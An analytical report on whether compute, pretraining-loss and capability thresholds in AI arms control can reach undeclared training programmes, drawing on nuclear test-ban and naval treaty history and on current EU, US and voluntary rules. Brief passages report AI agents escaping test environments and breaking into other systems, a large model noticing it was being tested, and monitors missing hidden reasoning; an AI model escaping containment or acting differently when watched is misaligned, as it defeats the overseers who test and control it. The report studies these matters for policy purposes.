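# Whether threshold-based arms control can bind actors who do not declare their programmes

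## What threshold agreements are and whom they cover

A threshold agreement is an arms control agreement whose duties begin above a stated quantity. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Several groups of researchers have proposed similar agreements for artificial intelligence, usually with the threshold set as an amount of computing. Such agreements rely heavily on members to report their activities above the threshold, and other members or an inspectorate check the reports. It is much less clear what these agreements can do about actors who report nothing.

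*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on the lessons of nuclear arms control for AI, considers a deliberately demanding case. The United States and China agree that neither will carry out an AI training run above a set amount of computation unless it has declared the run in advance and accepted monitoring. Suppose both then declare dozens of runs, and inspectors find every report accurate, but somebody trains a larger model in secret. It could be a third country that did not sign the agreement, one of the two signatories working in a military facility, or a company that has told no one, including its own government. The declarations would look the same in all three cases, though the remedies differ a great deal.

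### What an AI agreement would count

A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model. The computer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model performs well on the training data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, defines the term broadly to include both the long first stage of training on large datasets and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. Using a finished model to answer users' questions is called inference and does not count towards a limit on training.

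The size of a run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated in mid-2026 that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An agreement needs a rule for counting operations, because chips can calculate at different levels of numerical precision. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Scher and colleagues would also convert the total into half-precision operations and use whichever of the two figures is higher. Without an agreed method, two honest parties could declare different sizes for the same run.

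AI chips are processors specialised for this work, such as Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper lines, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. A single company in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Because the chips vary so much in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Scher and colleagues set that at 989 trillion half-precision operations per second. FLOP measures the amount of work done and H100-equivalents measure the rate of doing it, so thresholds in the two units are related. If chips achieve 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about a month for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone hiding the run could use only 10,000, but it would then take about ten months.

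*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines a data centre as a physical space that houses computing equipment. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. Epoch AI expected a much larger site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, to reach roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026.

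Proposals focus on computing mainly because chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, power and cool. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and leave little trace.

### Correct and complete

The threshold only determines which activity the agreement covers. The obligations above it vary by agreement. In Daley's case, there is a duty to give warning and submit to monitoring, while Scher and colleagues would prohibit the largest runs and require approval for those in a band below.

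A declaration is an operator's report, made directly or through its government, that an activity exceeds the threshold. It includes whatever facts the agreement requires, which under Scher and colleagues' draft would include the training code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. Verification means that someone else checks the report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief on the technical options, defines it as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, and cautions that self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight.

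Verification has to establish both whether a member's declarations are true (correctness) and whether the member has declared everything it should have (completeness).

A member might carry out ten runs above the line in a year and declare eight. Inspectors visit the eight sites, read the logs, re-run samples of the work and find no error. Correctness is eight out of eight, but completeness is eight out of ten, and a member with something to hide will probably hide the runs that matter most. If each of the two secret runs is ten times the size of a declared one, the declarations cover 8 units of computation out of 28, or about 29%. More visits to the eight declared sites would not change that figure unless they turned up traces of the other two runs. The inspectors cannot calculate the figure themselves because they do not know that the total is ten.

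If a country outside the agreement trains a model larger than any of these, it owes no declaration, so the lack of one does not count against completeness. An agreement can therefore be fully correct and complete and still miss the largest training run in the world.

The vocabulary comes from nuclear inspection, where annual results show the gap between the two standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' nuclear declarations, has comprehensive agreements covering all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Many states have added a protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* gives the results for the 137 states with both. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61, it could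 conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. This is not an accusation against the 61, but it shows how much harder the broader conclusion is to reach, even with inspectors, legal powers and decades of practice.

The negotiators of the standard nuclear agreement rejected a proposal to confine inspection to material that a state had reported, so inspectors had legal authority to look for undeclared material. Inspectors nonetheless concentrated on declared sites for two decades, until the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms (2022) now lists three aims for states with comprehensive agreements: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. If inspectors under an AI agreement audited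 only registered data centres, they would pursue only the first two aims.

In the IAEA's glossary, material is "undeclared" only if the state had a duty to declare it. A wider sense is more useful for AI, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when its operator had no duty to report it. In this report, an undeclared programme is any programme above the threshold that its operator has not reported, whether or not the operator belongs to the agreement.

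### Three kinds of undeclared actor

An outsider is a state or company that has not joined the agreement and so owes no declaration. Members have no right to enter its territory or demand its records, so they must rely on what they can observe from a distance and what they can withhold. Satellite observation doesn't require permission, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, and neither does much intelligence work. Against states outside their proposed agreement, Scher and colleagues would first use export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, then diplomacy and economic sanctions, and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the project.

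By contrast, a member state that conceals a programme has consented to scrutiny. Depending on the terms, its partners may compare its declarations with records of chip purchases, interview its researchers, or call a challenge inspection, which is a visit on demand to a place where they suspect a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also lists data centre suppliers' paperwork, infrared images, social media posts about construction work, and checks for hidden rooms inside declared buildings. But the state's government can obstruct scrutiny. Aircraft can look more closely than satellites but need access to the country's airspace. Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load, but only if the utility cooperates, and the government can pressure it not to. The government can also delay an inspection or intimidate a witness.

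Most of those obstacles become advantages when a private group is hiding from its own government. The state wants to find the programme, and it has police, courts, tax records and the power to license. Daley assumes that national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a further check, in which a developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the computers would confirm the notice before granting access. Legal protection for whistleblowers also helps, because a large project is hard to run without employees. Of the three actors, a private group seems the easiest to reach, at least while training needs a lot of conspicuous equipment.

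These categories overlap, however. A developer can avoid the rules at home by renting capacity in another jurisdiction, a workaround the Board mentions, and if that jurisdiction is an outsider, the home police have no powers there. A government may also know what a favoured company is doing and choose not to ask. To its partners, this concealing state would look like a government with an unruly company. Distributed training, in which many separate sites work on one model and exchange updates over a network, could put parts of a single run under several governments. This is presumably part of why Daley treats the two-country case as a simplification and says a real regime would need help from other states that host chips, cloud services and distributed capacity.

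### Bound in law and bound in practice

Whether an agreement can "bind" any of these actors depends on what the word means. The legal position of outside states is fairly clear. Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty in force binds its parties, and under Article 34 it creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent.

A state that has not joined a treaty can still acquire obligations from it in some cases. Under Article 35, a third state can take on a duty from a treaty if the parties intended this and the state accepts in writing. Under Article 38, a rule that began in a treaty may come to bind all states as customary law. Custom develops from what states generally do and accept as obligatory, so it offers little for an AI agreement that has yet to begin. Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty but not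 yet ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

A government can accept a treaty's principles without joining the treaty. Scher and colleagues describe how Taiwan does this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan is not a party, but it has repeatedly declared itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. They suggest something similar for AI, where Taiwan's chip factories make an agreement without it hard to imagine.

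The treaty places duties on states, which must pass them on to companies through national law. Until a member state passes a law that covers private developers, a company with an undeclared laboratory may be breaking no law. The state cannot use this gap as an excuse, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a party from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

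An actor is bound in practice when it cannot go ahead, or would lose too much by doing so, regardless of what it has signed. The most developed example is the denial of supplies. Members of the NPT undertake not to provide nuclear material or specialised equipment to any state without nuclear weapons, even for peaceful purposes, unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. The duty falls on the seller, which has consented to it, but even a buyer that has consented to nothing must accept inspection of that material or go without. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes the same arrangement for computing, a "Secure Chips Agreement" whose members would restrict outsiders' access to the most advanced chips.

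Exposure can also constrain an outsider. Publishing satellite pictures of a secret data centre may alarm neighbours and prompt suppliers to pull out, even though it does not prove a breach. Threats of sanctions or sabotage add more pressure, but the target may retaliate or speed up its programme. All these pressures have limits that a legal duty does not. For example, a chip embargo works only while the outsider needs the members' chips, and it does not affect chips the outsider has already bought.

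Signatures are a poor measure of whom an agreement restrains, because an actor's legal obligations can differ from its practical limits. A non-member that cannot buy chips is constrained even though it has no legal obligation under the agreement. A member with an undiscovered data centre is legally bound, but it can ignore the limits there until someone finds the site.

### Membership, detection and penalties

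How far a threshold agreement can restrain undeclared programmes depends on three quantities. One is the breadth of its membership, which determines how much of the world's computing must be declared. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Daley's agreement between these two countries would therefore start with most of the hardware on members' territory and about 18% elsewhere.

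Another is the capacity to detect, which can be expressed as the probability of finding a hidden programme within a stated time. Without it, as Koopmanschap and Barten observe, the regime monitors only the computing that actors choose to show. How much detection is enough is partly a political judgement. Daley recalls that in early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists had proposed neither number. Underground tests most needed inspecting, but that year's treaty did not cover them.

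The last is the penalty for concealment, meaning what a state loses once its partners discover the concealment and how likely they are to impose that loss. The IAEA expects deterrence to rise with its ability to detect, but even a high chance of discovery does not deter concealment if discovery has no consequences. A state outside the agreement faces a penalty only if the members are willing to penalise a state that has broken no promise to them.

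## How the line is drawn and why it moves

Whether anyone can detect an undeclared programme depends partly on what the threshold measures. Inspectors can check almost any quantity if the operator opens its buildings and records to them, but someone hiding a programme will not do that. A threshold should therefore be judged by whether an outside party can tell, without the operator's help, that someone has crossed it. Past treaties set limits in tons of warship and kilotons of explosive yield. Proposals for AI use arithmetic operations, numbers of chips, prediction error or test scores, most of which are harder to check from outside than tonnage and yield were.

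### Tons and kilotons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and cruisers to 10,000. It provided for no inspectors. Each navy reported the displacement and main dimensions of its new ships, and the others relied on attachés, photographs and shipyard gossip to check those figures.

Large warships take years to build in known yards, so rivals usually knew that a ship existed. Its weight was harder to establish. Displacement is the weight of water that the hull pushes aside, which depends on the ship's length, beam and draught and on the shape of the hull below the waterline. A photograph shows the length and beam, but a navy could understate the draught by a tenth, and so the displacement by about a tenth, without anyone on the quay knowing. In 1936 an explosion damaged the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*, and when it put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar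 for repairs, the British could see that it was more than a thousand tons over the limit.

Outsiders also misjudged a much larger excess. Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936 and the following year laid down the battleship *Yamato*, which had a standard displacement of about 64,000 tons. For most of the war, American naval intelligence believed the ship had 16-inch guns, but they were 18-inch.

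Explosive yield is easier to observe, because an underground nuclear explosion sends seismic waves across borders. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's limit of 150 kilotons, an American seismologist could detect a large Soviet test from thousands of kilometres away. The difficulty was in converting the signal into a yield. Seismic magnitude *m* rises with the logarithm of the yield *Y*, roughly as

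*m* = *a* + 0.8 log₁₀ *Y*

where *a* depends on the rock. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, which added roughly 0.35 to the magnitude of a given explosion. An analyst who used the Nevada value of *a* would overestimate a Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7. A legal test of 150 kilotons would then look like one of about 410.

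In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists disputed the accusation on these grounds. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a test at its own site, with instruments close to the explosion. A 1990 protocol allowed such measurements for the larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed. Outsiders could recognise a gross violation alone, but they needed the tester's cooperation to judge a yield near the limit.

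### Below what instruments can see

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 set the limit at zero, banning every nuclear explosion, however small. It has not entered into force, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor for explosions and sample the air for radioactive particles. The CTBTO says the network can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. A state could therefore break the rule with a smaller explosion and reasonably expect the network to miss it.

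An American accusation in February 2026 concerned tests inside that band. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had secretly carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He also said that China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to hide its activity. Decoupling means setting off the device in a large underground cavity, which can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of as much as 70. With that much weakening, a 300-ton explosion would look like one of about four tons.

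Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. Another American official then cited a signal from a station in Kazakhstan. The CTBTO confirmed that the station had recorded two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart, but said they were too small for anyone to identify the cause with confidence from those data. China denied having tested.

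The public evidence doesn't settle whether China conducted such a test. The United States may hold unreleased intelligence, and a test that small could have taken place without producing a clear seismic signal. A limit of zero avoids legal arguments about yields and may still deter a government that fears exposure by a defector, but outside instruments cannot verify compliance with it.

AI proposals can have the same gap between the legal limit and what inspectors can detect. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require the registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which is two standard servers drawing around 16 kilowatts. Satellite searches become unreliable below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than 600 times that limit. To enforce a limit that low, governments would have to know where the chips went when they left the factory.

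### Counting operations and counting chips

An outsider trying to estimate the size of a training run can start from a simple product:

FLOP = number of chips × rated speed × share of that speed achieved × time spent training

Satellite pictures and electricity use may give a fair idea of how many chips a site has, but little idea of how fast they ran, for how long, or whether they were training a model at all. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of rated speed for a year can perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is enough for twelve training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the site could also have spent the year answering customers' questions.

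Estimates of training computation are also incomplete for well-known models. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database of 1,102 notable models, reports that about half have no figure for training computation, and many of the gaps are among the newest leading models. The highest estimate is now about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. These models are all publicly known, whereas an analyst studying a hidden model would have no release date or price list to work from.

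A limit on cluster size does better on the outsider's test because it applies to the equipment itself. But it restricts what an operator could do, regardless of what the operator is doing, so it also covers clusters that only run finished models. Some proposals use both kinds of limit. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements and found that four specify numbers. Besides the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The table gives their figures, with speeds also converted into approximate H100-equivalents.

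| Proposal | Training run prohibited above | Training run licensed or monitored above | Cluster prohibited above | Cluster licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP per second (100 H100s) |
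| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |

Post-training is any training of a model after its first stage. Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capability, however many FLOP they use.

The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand because they have different aims. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP lies just above the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, so it would stop the next generation of models but allow existing ones. A limit of 10²⁴ would have prohibited most of the leading models of the past few years.

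Limits on cluster size can reinforce limits on training runs. At 40% of rated speed, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would permit needs about eight years to reach their prohibited 10²⁷ FLOP, while the largest under Aguirre's proposal needs between nine and ten months. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach Scher and colleagues' 10²⁴ limit, but only 18 days to reach the 10²² at which monitoring starts. An outsider who could confirm that no cluster exceeded the limit would therefore also have some idea of the largest possible run, provided nobody was combining clusters.

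### How a computing threshold drifts

A kiloton today is the same amount of energy as in 1974, so a fixed limit on yield keeps its meaning. A limit on ship tonnage was less stable. The Treaty of Versailles restricted Germany to armoured ships of 10,000 tons, but Germany used welding and diesel engines to fit six 11-inch guns on ships it declared at that weight. These "pocket battleships" were somewhat over the limit, but much of the gain came from better engineering.

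Computing thresholds drift much faster. Researchers keep finding better training methods, which Epoch AI describes as allowing models to reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation required for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took *C* operations at the start takes *C*/3ᵗ after *t* years. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. The next table shows the computation required for the same capability over four years and the number of H100-equivalents that could finish the run in 30 days at 40% of rated speed.

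| Years elapsed | FLOP for the same capability | H100-equivalents for a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 98,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,600 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |

The threefold rate is an assumption, and a faster or slower rate would change the dates but not the direction. At this rate, a cluster that satellites could easily find at the start is close to the limit of what they can detect after two years, and well below it after three. An operator willing to wait longer could use even fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that newer chips make detection harder still, because they fit the same computing capacity into a smaller building.

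If the parties leave the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, it becomes more permissive every year. After two years, a training run just under it would give the capability that took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, which is close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If they lower the limit to keep up, it covers more companies and universities, and hidden violations need less equipment. The models that someone can train below the detection limit keep getting better, whereas a state can learn only a limited amount from a nuclear test of a few hundred tons, and that amount doesn't grow much from one year to the next.

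There is evidence that the drift has already undermined one common threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than this, including some that "pushed the frontier of capabilities". The figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic had expected larger runs. According to a March 2025 blog note (Willison, 2025), the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger.

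McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had been recommending since June that regulators lower their threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish thought this might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

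The statement covers "most" models without naming any. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that it is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. The most capable models may therefore still require more than that, but the statement does show that a developer can release leading models from below a threshold that others treated as the start of the frontier. backslashN concluded that this was bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying computation, because unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers had assumed.

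Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news site 机器之心. He added that computing is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need a great deal of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If Kaplan is right, limits on run size will fail before limits on the amount of equipment do. A secret laboratory might need only a modest final run, but it would probably need many more chips to discover how to do it.

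### A limit on pretraining loss

One response to drift is to measure the model itself rather than the effort that went into it. Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that AI developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in their own call for limits.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a text, a token being a word or part of one. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

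*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁)

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the model's probability for token *xᵢ* given those before it. A model that assigned every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, *e*ᴸ. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model's uncertainty is on average equivalent to a choice between two or three equally likely tokens.

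Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI systems comes mostly from training a good predictor on a very large body of data. Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, and in Pachocki's view surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression. This makes pretraining loss attractive as a limit, because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number and, unlike benchmarks, doesn't reach a ceiling. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it may give warning of abilities nobody has yet thought to test. It also reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a FLOP count misses.

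Under the proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the recent pace, compared with almost a year and a half at the earlier one.

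However, figures from different companies are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that uses 1,300 has a loss of 0.69 and appears to have reached Pachocki's window. A common test text and a correction for the number of tokens would make the figures comparable, but the developers would have to agree on both.

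Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises loss as a research tool but raises deeper objections to using it as a limit, mainly that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. With a loss of 0.902, o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

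Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart.

Kaplan also argues that developers could game the measure by making a model's loss look worse without making the finished product worse. This would cost them little because customers don't pay for low loss. Understating a score on capability tests is harder, since it requires either weakening the product or lying about it.

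Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the larger and better-pretrained models showed less misaligned behaviour; scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that stronger pretraining lets a model do more of its reasoning where monitors cannot read it.

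Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much a limit on loss would slow progress. It uses 19 reasoning models with published weights (the trained parameters), released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity on new text, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a linear relationship between ECI score, perplexity and release date. At fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

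If the result carries over to the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume this, especially because developers would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't restrict, which would probably make it weaker than the estimate suggests. A loss threshold therefore drifts too, though it accounts for one major source of drift that a FLOP threshold does not.

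For undeclared programmes, how Ivanov obtained the data matters as much as the result. Ivanov could measure perplexity without anyone's permission because the weights were public. But for the 13 OpenAI models in Cotra and Denain's analysis, the company measured the losses itself, on text from its own codebase, and outsiders learned the figures when it chose to publish them. Outsiders cannot tell a model's loss from the building that houses it, a power line or a shipment of chips.

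### Testing capability directly

The most direct threshold is a stated capability, such as being able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack or to do AI research without human help. It needs no adjustment for better algorithms, because it covers a dangerous model however little compute was used to train it. It also covers gains from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss leaves out. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would give at least as much attention to AI's share of the work of developing models, and to whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

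Testing is difficult even on models that anyone can use. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The strongest models are often not public. In November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its index, against 179.4 for its best released model. Outsiders could not have tested the difference, and they know about it because Kaplan published the scores.

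Closer access helps outside evaluators, but the developer still sets the terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rested on unusually good access to the company. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to go further by placing outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

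Pretraining loss and test results are the measures closest to capability, but they require access to the model or to honest records of it. A developer that hasn't declared its programme provides neither. Unless someone leaks or steals the model, outsiders have to look for the chips, power and people behind it, even though these are a less and less reliable guide to what the model can do.

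## What current AI rules and pledges leave undeclared

Most AI rules in force rely on developers to report their own models. European Union law requires developers to give notice of models that pass a computing threshold. The United States has a voluntary accord with six companies, some state laws, and federal bills that Congress has not passed. Company leaders have proposed limits that would go further. These measures cover different developers at different stages of a model's development and use, and a developer with something to hide can use the gaps between them without breaking any rule.

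### The European threshold

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, is the closest thing in force to a threshold agreement. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

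The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is low by current standards, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 94 times as high. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the smallest that satellite searches can find reliably, could reach the threshold in a month. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk, so staying just under the threshold doesn't guarantee exemption.

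Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can designate a model it was never notified of once it learns the model exists. These powers are strong against a provider the Commission already suspects but do little to help it find one it has never heard of.

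The EU AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Act therefore covers a Californian company that sells access in Paris, but not a laboratory that trains a larger model and offers nothing in Europe. The Act's explanatory text suggests that a model may not count as "on the market" if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own AI research could argue that the model fits this description.

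Another exclusion covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but its scope is now disputed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other systems. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* reported that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the exclusion exempts such testing from the law. In December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

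The Act gives some support to a broader reading, because the duty to notify can arise while a model is still in training. But if the lawyers who read it more narrowly are right, the Commission could do little about a provider's internal use of a very large model until the provider prepares to release it.

### Voluntary pledges

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) does cover training. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control over frontier models. The company monitors each model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee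 of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the task force that oversees it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. Each company must set up its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) also reports a January date for board reviews.

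An auditor under the Accord would assess whether a company's controls work. An auditor who tested only those controls would have no particular reason to find a secret project run outside them. No Chinese developer has signed the Accord, and neither has Microsoft or Amazon.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has more signers but weaker commitments. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States and China have about 82% of the world's AI computing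 capacity. Incident alerts also come only after the event and depend on someone being willing to send them.

### State law and the bills in Congress

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that California and New York already require developers to test frontier models and publish summaries of the results. California's law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Large developers must also summarise for the state the catastrophic risks from using such models internally, which helps close a gap in the European rules. But the law's threshold is ten times the European one, and according to McCandlish, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it.

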